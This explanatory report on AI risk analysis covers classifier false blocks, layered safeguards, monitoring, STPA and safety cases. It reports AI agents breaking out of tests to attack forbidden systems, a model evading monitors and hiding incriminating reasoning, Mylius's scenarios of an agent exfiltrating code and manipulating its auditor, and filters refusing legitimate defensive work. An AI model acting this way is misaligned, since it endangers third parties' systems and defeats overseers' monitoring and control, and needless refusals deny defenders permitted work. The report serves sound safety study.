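Even an accurate classifier may block mostly harmless sessions, because attackers are rare. Suppose one session in 1,000 is hostile, and a classifier blocks 99% of hostile sessions and 1% of harmless ones. In a million sessions, it would block 990 hostile ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91% of the blocked sessions would be harmless. Security workers would probably be overrepresented among the people wrongly blocked, because their ordinary work resembles an attack.

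The companies publish few figures for this kind of error. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1's underlying model refused none of the harmless but sensitive requests sent directly to it, and 0.34% of those sent through Anthropic's chat website. Anthropic ran these tests without the production classifiers, so the figures exclude the blocks that security workers complain about. Anthropic expects Fable 5.1's safeguards to block fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than those of Claude Opus 5, which is less capable at hacking.

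Tighter safeguards often flag or refuse more harmless requests too. After a report from Amazon described a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked it in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones. Better training can sometimes improve both the refusal of harmful requests and the handling of legitimate ones, as OpenAI reports for Astra's handling of sensitive requests in general.

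In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted defenders. A month later, OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that don't appear to involve cybersecurity.

In the invented model, if safeguards deny help to 80% of hostile attempts, 26 break-ins a year remain before counting the defenders' gain. Keeping the skill is better than removing it as long as defenders cut that number below 20, a reduction of about 23%. Defenders originally cut break-ins by a third, so the safeguards can take away almost a third of that gain before removal becomes the better choice. A developer can check for this loss by asking vetted defenders how many repairs they abandoned or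 delayed because of a block.

### Monitoring use

A classifier usually judges one conversation, while monitoring looks for patterns across many, such as an account that asks about the same hospital's software for a week. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk and gives its monitoring systems more context about them. It also reviews activity afterwards, and can then close an account or help the victim understand what happened. Monitoring is therefore preventive if it detects someone preparing a break-in, and mitigating if the break-in has already happened.

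Monitoring also covers the pathway in which an AI agent breaks into a system with no criminal involved. OpenAI runs classifiers on Astra's reasoning and actions whenever customers use it with tools, and the classifiers can stop a task automatically. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, the user may then have to review the action before the model continues.

OpenAI also used the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face break-in to see whether models would attack nearby systems instead of completing the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra in none. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

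Astra may need monitoring less often, but it is also harder to monitor. It is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

Someone must also act on the alert. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff let the test continue. The company's internal monitoring of Astra now pages people who can stop the work.

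### Checks outside the AI system

Software updates protect a hospital whether the attacker used the invented model, another model or none. But first someone has to find the flaw, the supplier has to write and test a patch, and the hospital has to install it, perhaps after waiting for a night when it can restart the server. AI may speed up the first two steps without changing the third.

Governments can pay to repair flaws before attackers have the skill to find them. Bernardi and colleagues cite two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which invested in hardening infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding flaws to spread.

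For biological weapons, companies that make DNA to order can carry out one such check. Before filling an order, they can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and ask who the customer is. This stops some people who have obtained good instructions but can't make the DNA themselves. A customer whom one company turns away can try another, so the check is only as good as the least careful supplier. A government can require every supplier in its country to screen, though other countries may not follow.

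A developer does not control any of these checks. If it relies on them when deciding to release a model, it should find out whether the hospitals have installed the patches and the suppliers are screening their orders.

### Response, recovery and compensation

After the break-in, the hospital's staff have to find the intruder, disconnect the affected machines and work out what the intruder accessed or changed. AI models can help with this unless their filters block the work, as happened at Hugging Face. Anthropic now classifies incident response as benign, and in its tests Fable 5.1 blocked far less defensive work than Fable 5. A developer can therefore make recovery harder or easier, even though the hospital is in charge of it.

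Recovery depends on preparation. In the pathway described earlier, backups on the same network as the records failed, and staff who have never practised working on paper will be slow at it. Bernardi and colleagues suggest drills for restarting a power grid or repairing compromised systems, and spare systems such as backup power for hospitals.

Compensation pays for harm that recovery can't undo. Bernardi and colleagues give the example that suitable schemes can reduce harm by spreading the cost of attacks, but they don't test this. A payout can keep a small clinic open after an attack, though it can't undo the harm to a patient whose operation came too late. A clinic that expects someone else to pay may also spend less on backups, which an insurer can counter by covering only clinics that test theirs.

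Telling other organisations about an attack helps them prevent the next one. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 specialists on measures to reduce large-scale AI risks. Between 70% and 91% agreed that this kind of information sharing would be effective, depending on the risk, compared with 51% to 84% for filters on requests and answers. These are opinions, not measured results. The survey asked respondents to assume that the law required each measure and that companies carried it out well, and only about 8% of respondents worked in industry.

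### Finding gaps with avoid, defend and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues' three kinds of adaptation make a useful checklist. Avoidance makes the harmful use of AI less likely, defence stops that use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits what follows. An analyst can fill in a row for each pathway and look for weak or empty boxes. The initial harm is the break-in in every row except the last, where it is the release of a pathogen.

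| Pathway | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal locks the hospital's records | threat of prosecution | software updates | backups, paper procedures, insurance |
| Thief publishes patients' records | threat of prosecution | software updates | encryption, compensation |
| AI agent breaks in during a test | | software updates | backups, help from the developer |
| Novice makes a pathogen | threat of prosecution | screening of DNA orders | vaccines, treatment, quarantine |

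The table leaves out the developer's own filters and account checks because Bernardi and colleagues count these as changes to the capability. The empty box is in the AI agent's row because the threat of prosecution can't deter a program. Until the attack reaches the hospital, protection depends entirely on how well the developer isolates its tests. Making the developer pay for the damage would give it a reason to isolate them better, which would partly fill the box.

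Prosecution happens after a crime but belongs under avoidance, because its main effect is to deter people from committing one. It does little to deter criminals who live in countries that won't arrest them. Bernardi and colleagues suggest international agreements on cyberterrorism partly for this reason.

Software updates are the only defence in all three rows about the hospital, so if the hospital falls behind on them, all three pathways open at once. An analyst might add a second defence that doesn't depend on updates, such as keeping the records server off the internet. Remedy is weakest where the harm is permanent. Nobody can make published medical records private again, whereas a country can rerun an election that someone manipulated with AI, as several have done for other reasons.

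### When two layers fail together

The fifth premise in the argument for downstream safeguards is that they are sufficient. For the invented model, they must deny help to more than two thirds of hostile attempts. Suppose the account check alone would stop 60% of attempts and the request filter alone would stop 50%. Neither is enough by itself, so the decision depends on how many of the same attempts both would stop.

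The account check lets 40% of attempts through. If the filter works independently of the account check, it stops half of those, so together they stop 80% of attempts. If the filter stops only attempts that the account check would also have stopped, together they stop 60%. If defensive use cuts break-ins by a third, the number of break-ins each year is (2/3)(50 − 30s), as before.

| Case | Hostile attempts denied help | Break-ins a year |
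|---|---|---|
| Filter adds nothing to the account check | 60% | 21.3 |
| Developer removes the skill | | 20 |
| Both layers are weak against professionals | 71% | 19.1 |
| Layers are independent | 80% | 17.3 |

The same two safeguards can therefore make keeping the skill better or worse than removing it. The third row covers a case where half of the attempts come from amateurs and half from professionals. The account check stops 90% of the amateurs and 30% of the professionals, and the filter stops 80% of the amateurs and 20% of the professionals. The overall rates are still 60% and 50%, but most attempts that pass the account check come from professionals, and the filter stops few of those, so keeping the skill is only slightly better than removing it.

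The analyst needs to know how often the filter catches an attempt that has passed the account check. In the example, catching one in six is enough to reach the break-even point. A developer could measure this rate by giving its testers approved accounts and seeing how many of their attempts the filter stops. Published results usually don't include this figure because they cover either the model alone or the whole system.

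Safety engineers call it a common mode failure when several parts of a system fail in the same way at the same time. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) apply this idea to AI in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, warning that two models trained on the same data probably have similar limitations, and that a model adapted to guard another may share its weaknesses if both come from the same underlying model. Their warning is a reason to test for shared weaknesses, but they give no failure rates to show how large the overlap is. An account check and a software update are less likely to share a fault than two language models are.

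McDermid and colleagues also observe that traditional safety engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million operations, while tests of AI safeguards have found jailbreak success rates in the tens of percent. Astra's 8.5% on difficult prompts is lower, but still far from one in a million. The lower standard may be acceptable for an attack that also has to get past an updated server, but it would be much harder to defend if one answer could help start a pandemic.

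The fifth premise is plausible for amateurs who have to use a developer's service. It is unproven for professionals because the results that would settle it are missing. Once the weights are public, the premise is false for the developer's safeguards, and protection depends almost entirely on the hospital's defences.

Safeguards that act after the break-in don't rescue the premise. Suppose tested backups cut the average loss from $1 million to $0.6 million.

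| Case | Yearly loss before | Yearly loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the skill, independent layers | $17.3 million | $10.4 million |
| Remove the skill | $20 million | $12 million |
| Keep the skill, fully overlapping layers | $21.3 million | $12.8 million |

Backups don't change the order of the developer's options because they reduce the loss by the same proportion under each one. They are still worth having because they save $8 million a year if the developer removes the skill, about three times the $2.7 million difference between removing the skill and keeping it with independent layers. Backups would affect the choice only if they worked better against one kind of break-in than another, for example if attackers with the model moved too fast for the hospital to save its latest records.

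### Dividing duties between developer and deployer

A deployer is a company that builds a product on someone else's model. Suppose a firm uses the invented model to build a maintenance assistant for hospitals. The developer knows what the model can do and can test it more thoroughly than the firm can, but the firm knows the hospitals' networks, which the developer has never seen.

McDermid and colleagues call this split upstream and downstream safety, though they use the terms differently from this report. For them, upstream safety covers a developer's work on a general model, including its filters, and downstream safety covers the finished system where people use it. They argue that nobody can judge the risk without knowing where the system will be used. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on how hard it can push a frail resident, while the same robot in a factory mainly needs a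 reliable way to switch it off before maintenance.

Carmakers have tried to assess some parts separately from any particular car. McDermid and colleagues have found this harder than analysing an actual design, because the analyst has to consider every way someone might use the part. Their example is an electric motor that might drive one wheel or a whole axle. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses, so its developer can't do the deployer's analysis in advance.

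The developer can instead tell deployers how its model tends to fail, and each deployer can work out what that would mean in its own setting. For instance, models often do worse when conditions differ from their training. A self-driving car maker would therefore ask whether French and German road signs have the same meanings and sizes. The hospital firm would ask what its assistant does with a twenty-year-old scanner that hardly appears in the training data. McDermid and colleagues say researchers still need to develop a systematic way to work out what a model's general failures mean in a particular setting.

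For the maintenance assistant, the developer would test the model's hacking skill, run the filters and report known weaknesses. The firm would decide which servers the assistant can reach and require a person's approval before it changes any of them. The hospital would install the updates, staff the alarm and keep the backups on a separate network.

McDermid and colleagues would divide the work among regulators in a similar way. The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency can judge an AI system that plans ships' routes, but it lacks the legal power and the staff to deal with risks outside shipping. A national AI regulator could handle direct uses of general models and failures that cross industries, such as the booking systems for every kind of transport failing at once. It could also advise the specialist regulators, which would report to it any problem that reached beyond their own industry.

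Two companies can still each leave a safeguard to the other. The developer might loosen its filter for the hospital firm because it trusts the firm to check its own users, while the firm skips those checks because it relies on the filter. Anthropic addresses this in its rules for verified security customers, which by default cover only work on the customer's own systems. A customer that wants to do security work for others has to apply separately.

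## Checking what a linear chain leaves out

When two companies each rely on the other to provide a safeguard, the AI model can end up unguarded even though nothing has broken down and both companies acted on reasonable beliefs. A bow-tie diagram drawn from their plans would show two working barriers.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that accidents of this kind are becoming more common and more important. Fault trees, bow-ties and similar tools are based on the idea that an accident starts when a part fails or an operator makes an error. Engineers therefore look for the chain of failures and put barriers between its links. Software rarely fails in that sense. It more often causes accidents by doing what its developers intended in a setting where that is unsafe.

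Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside. It did react, and produced gas. An automatic system then closed the outlet to the flare tower, as its designers intended, to keep liquid out of the tower, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded. According to Leveson, the safety devices all worked as designed.

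A barrier that works can help to cause harm, as one did at Moerdijk. In a milder case, filters hindered Hugging Face's response to its break-in. A bow-tie diagram leaves out this possibility because it shows working barriers only as preventing harm.

The causes at Moerdijk went back years. Tests had once shown that the catalyst didn't react with ethylbenzene, but the catalyst's composition changed over time and nobody repeated the tests. The change had already led to similar incidents at other Shell sites, without an explosion. *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016) quotes Leveson, who describes what leads up to an accident as a feedback process that fails to keep a system safe as its performance changes. A chain that an analyst draws only once, at the design stage, can go out of date as those tests did.

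### STPA step by step

Leveson proposes to remedy this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. People and programs have to keep a system within safe limits, which requires knowing what state it is in. The method has four steps, shown here for the invented hospital.

The analyst first lists the losses to avoid, such as a patient getting the wrong treatment, and the conditions that could lead to them. In STPA, these conditions are hazards, meaning dangerous states of the whole system, which is closer to what we have called the event. For example, the wards may be relying on records an intruder can change. The analyst then writes a rule that excludes this state, which is that the wards must never rely on such records.

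The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who can give orders to whom or what, and what information comes back. At the hospital, a technician can disconnect the records server, an alarm alerts her to intruders, and a manager can order her to keep the server running. The technician and the manager each act on what they believe about the state of the system, and they may be wrong.

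Next, the analyst takes each order or action and asks how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities to go through.

| Unsafe control action | Example: the technician disconnects the server |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes the action | She leaves the server connected, and the intruder changes the records |
| Someone takes it when it does harm | She disconnects it during an operation, and the surgeon can't see the patient's allergies |
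| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | She disconnects it after the intruder has reached the backups |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | She reconnects it before she has removed the intruder |

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might happen. The technician might leave the server connected because the alarm has been false nine nights out of ten, or because the manager has told her the wards can't cope without it. She might also give the right command and see a success message even though the server stays online.

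On the hospital's bow-tie, disconnecting the server was only a barrier. The second row of the table shows that it can also hurt a patient, so the hospital needs a paper list of allergies in the operating theatre before anyone disconnects the server.

### What STPA found at an AI company

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a hypothetical company that uses an AI agent for its own research. The agent can work on secret code and use the web, and the company doesn't know whether to trust it. The analysis focuses on the danger that the agent would send the code outside the company. The safeguards include a less capable model that checks the agent's work, a human auditor, and a team that can shut the agent down.

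In one of Mylius's four scenarios, the team notices the agent trying to send code out but delays the shutdown so that urgent research can finish. Mylius lists several causes, none of them a technical fault. The company's research goals conflict with its security rules, and the team wrongly believes that closer monitoring will be enough. Security staff lack the authority to overrule research managers, and the decision-maker underestimates how serious a leak would be.

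The other scenarios mix technical and human causes. In one, a bug stops the agent's memory from resetting between tasks, and nothing checks whether the reset worked. In another, the agent finds a different way to keep information from one task to the next. In the last, it persuades the auditor to approve suspicious work.

OpenAI's on-call staff did something similar when they let the test continue before the Hugging Face break-in, though their reasons may have been different.

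A bow-tie of Mylius's case would have the code leaving the company at its centre, with the monitor, the auditor and the shutdown as barriers on the left. The delay would fit as a shutdown that came too late, and a careful analyst might write "pressure to finish research" beside it. But an analyst could draw the bow-tie without asking who can overrule the team responsible for the shutdown. The same pressure could also hurry the auditor and shorten the tests of the monitor, so one cause could weaken three barriers that look separate. The lines run from the agent towards the harm, which leaves no natural place to show the agent influencing the auditor meant to check it.

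This is modest evidence for STPA. Mylius chose the four scenarios to illustrate the method and says that other systematic methods might find the same causes. The baseline was an earlier sketch of a safety argument whose writers hadn't tried to cover everything. Mylius also cites more practical evidence from a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

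### Why people still draw chains

Leveson's model of accidents includes chains of events and adds other causes. Chains are still worth drawing, partly because a group of people can read them easily. *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (2024) proposes a more complex bow-tie, but says the simple kind is as popular as ever after some forty years because the pictures prompt focused discussion. Mylius thinks control diagrams also help people share an understanding of a system, though they may look confusing at first.

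Analysts can also use chains to calculate risk. The finding that safeguards must stop two thirds of hostile attempts came from assigning a probability to each step in a chain. STPA produces no probabilities. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce safe limits, and Mylius argues that expert judgement may suit frontier AI better than numbers because there is so little data. That may be right for a disaster without precedent, but a developer can't use expert judgement to determine whether a filter that stops 70% of attempts is good enough.

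No one has also established how much more STPA finds. Leveson, who co-wrote the method's handbook, says there have been very few scientific comparisons. In the one she considers most useful, an experienced team had analysed a fertiliser plant with HAZOP, a traditional method that looks for deviations from the intended design. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement that contributed to a later hydrogen fire. The comparison covers only one plant, but it shows that thorough traditional work can leave a serious gap.

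A reasonable compromise is to draw the chain first, then apply STPA to the barriers the decision depends on. In the invented model, those would be the account check and the request filter.

### Harms that build up without an event

Some harms have no single event to put at the centre of a bow-tie. Suppose the hospital has 40 known software flaws waiting for repair. Ten new ones arrive every month and staff fix ten, so the backlog stays the same. AI tools then double the rate at which people find flaws, but staff still fix only ten a month, so the backlog grows to 160 after a year. The hospital has become much easier to attack, but the change happened gradually rather than on any one day.

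The remedy is to monitor the size of the backlog instead of waiting for an event. If the managers agree in advance to hire help when the backlog reaches 80, they will act after four months. These numbers are made up, and a real backlog may not grow so steadily. If overworked staff start to leave, repairs slow down, the backlog grows faster, and more staff leave. This is a feedback loop, in which an effect strengthens its own cause, and a diagram that runs only from left to right can't show it. *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, by Marais and Leveson, proposes modelling such behaviour with system dynamics, which simulates how the parts of an organisation affect one another over time.

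*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. Most writing on existential risk from AI describes a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system suddenly destroying humanity. Kasirzadeh describes a second type, called accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens, the citizens resist, and the governments respond with more surveillance. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers every attempt to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

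A bow-tie centred on the cyberattack would identify the immediate causes correctly, but the attack does so much damage because of what happened before it. Strengthening power grids would still leave a fragile society exposed to other triggers.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread quickly, but societies recovered, so we can learn little from it about whether a collapse would be permanent.

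Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh sees this as a reason to build better monitoring. Separate bodies would each watch one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. They would need to know when the combined disruptions were approaching a dangerous threshold, but the paper leaves setting thresholds to later work, so the proposal doesn't yet specify when officials should act.

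Total risk may also rise unnoticed if a developer compares each new model only with the last one, because the baseline keeps moving, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Suppose a developer lets each release add up to 10% to the number of break-ins expected with its predecessor. From an invented starting point of 20 a year, the expected number could reach 52 after ten releases, even though every release passed the test. Comparing each release with the original 20 would reveal the increase.

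### When the cause lies in the situation

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, criticise the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents because it draws attention to the last step before the harm. They suggest also looking at structural risk, which comes from the incentives and surroundings in which people build and use a technology.

One example is the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but Uber's engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

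An analyst can show this on a bow-tie by noting the commercial pressure beside the brake. Other structural causes can't be shown this way because they don't correspond to any barrier. According to one explanation of the First World War, which historians still debate, interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended, and nobody misused them.

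Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest looking for a structural cause by asking whether the risk would have been much the same if one person had acted differently. If so, replacing that person won't help. Competitors have to change together, through regulation, liability rules or international agreements. This is difficult because they must agree on the problem and what limits to set, and someone must be able to detect and punish violations. Grey and Segerie (2025) also point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that some harms, such as a growing concentration of power, don't require any single AI system to behave badly.

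### Attackers and agents that change course

A diagram drawn before a barrier exists shows how attackers behaved before they encountered it. Suppose the invented model's safeguards stop 80% of hostile attempts at first, but only 50% after six months because attackers learn to disguise their requests. There are then about 23 break-ins a year, more than the 20 expected without the skill, so keeping the skill has become the worse choice even though the developer has changed nothing.

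Attackers who can't get past a barrier may switch to another route on the diagram, such as using an open-weight model. After adding a barrier, the analyst should work out what a blocked attacker would try next, add that route, and have someone test it. The testers need to know how the barrier works and be free to change tactics, because testing with a fixed list of known attacks shows only how well the barrier resists those attacks.

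AI agents can change course too, as they did before the Hugging Face break-in. Tests like OpenAI's, in which agents look for ways out, can find routes that nobody thought to draw. In Mylius's auditor scenario, the agent gets the auditor to let it through the barrier instead of going round it. The company could ask a second person to check the auditor's decisions, or rotate auditors so the agent can't build a relationship with one of them.

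Leveson says STPA can handle deliberate causes as well as accidental ones, because the analyst looks for any scenario that leads to the loss. This helps when the adversary adapts, since the rule that secret code must not leave the company stays the same whichever route an agent tries. But a list of scenarios doesn't show which one an adversary will choose. Mylius took the threat model as given, and most users of STPA will also need a threat model.

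### Consequences that become new hazards

A bow-tie diagram ends with the consequences at its right-hand edge, but those consequences may lead to further harm. An intruder at the hospital might steal a password to the network of the firm that maintains the hospital's software, and from there reach other hospitals. The stolen password is both a consequence of the first break-in and a hazard that could lead to the next.

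If each break-in leads on average to *r* others, the total number for each original break-in is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

as long as *r* is less than 1. With an invented *r* of 0.5, 20 original break-ins become 40 in total. With 0.8, they become 100. If *r* is 1 or more, the number keeps growing until the attackers run out of targets or somebody stops them.

Changing passwords quickly after a break-in reduces *r*. This is a mitigating barrier for the first hospital and a preventive one for the others, so an analyst who looks at only one hospital will undervalue it. To avoid this, the analyst can ask whether each consequence could become a source of harm and, if so, start a new bow-tie with that consequence as the hazard. The analyst can stop when following the harm further would no longer change the decision.

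### Hazards in frontier AI safety cases

In a safety case, a developer sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that a product is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The nuclear and aviation industries have long used safety cases, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found that researchers who propose safety cases for frontier AI often depart from the established practice they claim to follow.

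Nobody has settled which hazardous events a developer should look for. Some proposals count only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, while others include a model's ability to help make weapons. Feakins and colleagues ask how these definitions would apply to a model whose training gave it a slightly wrong goal. It isn't clear whether the wrong goal counts only once the damage reaches billions of dollars, or only if the model is superintelligent and scheming.

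Their own example has a similar problem. They quote the Guide 51 definitions but list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as a hazardous event instead of a hazard. They do the same with deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others.

Feakins and colleagues also object that most of the proposals begin too late, with a finished model that is considered safe to release because tests have found nothing dangerous. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights supply only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start the safety argument before training and keep it up to date until they retire the model. They acknowledge that some proposals mention these earlier stages but give little detail.

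A safety case that starts too late can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision someone has already made. Leveson gives the example of a British Nimrod military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The accident report found that the safety work had concentrated on showing the aircraft was safe, when it should have looked for features that might be unsafe.

The Oxford review by Ziosi and colleagues, published in February 2026, found gaps in how developers identify each part of the chain. Its 29 authors include Chin, Murray and Wisakanto, so some of the criticism comes from people who build these models.

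Many companies' frameworks focus on a model's capabilities and tendencies as sources of risk. They are less systematic about the tools a model can use, how people interact with it, and the setting in which they use it. Ziosi and colleagues class this as a failure of practice, meaning that the field broadly agrees on what to do but companies don't do it consistently. This gap is the easiest for an outsider to spot. The invented model's analysis has it if it gives a hacking score but doesn't mention internet access.

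Events are difficult to identify because past incidents are a poor guide. Many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they tend to contain incidents that attracted public attention, which may not be the most likely or most severe. They also can't contain events that have never happened. Consequences may appear only after other companies have built products on a model, long after its developer assessed it.

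The evidence on controls, the review's term for barriers, is weaker still. Many are new, and some have no sustained record of use in real conditions. An engineer in an older industry can often look up how a type of valve tends to fail, but a developer that writes "request filter" on a bow-tie usually can't say how reliable the filter will be in a year. Ziosi and colleagues report no consensus on how to describe that uncertainty.

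### A reviewer's checklist

Anyone judging another person's analysis can start with these checks.

| What to check | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|
| Hazard, event and consequence are separate | The same phrase, such as "cyberattack", fills two of the three places |
| The analysis covers the tools, access and setting in which people will use the model | The only evidence about the hazard is a set of benchmark scores |
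| Someone is responsible for each barrier and can tell whether it is working | The only sign that a barrier works is that nothing has gone wrong yet |
| The analyst has asked how a working barrier could cause harm | Every barrier either holds or fails, and none has side effects |
| The causes go back further than the last mistake | The main recommendation is to retrain or replace one person |
| Slow harms have a fixed baseline and a level that triggers action | Each model is compared only with the one before it |
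| Testers have tried to get round the barriers and were free to change tactics | The test results are older than the barrier, or come from a fixed list of attacks |
| Consequences that could cause further harm have their own pathways | The diagram ends with "data stolen" or with the company's own losses |
| The analysis could have changed the decision | It is dated after the decision, and nothing in the design or the release plan changed because of it |
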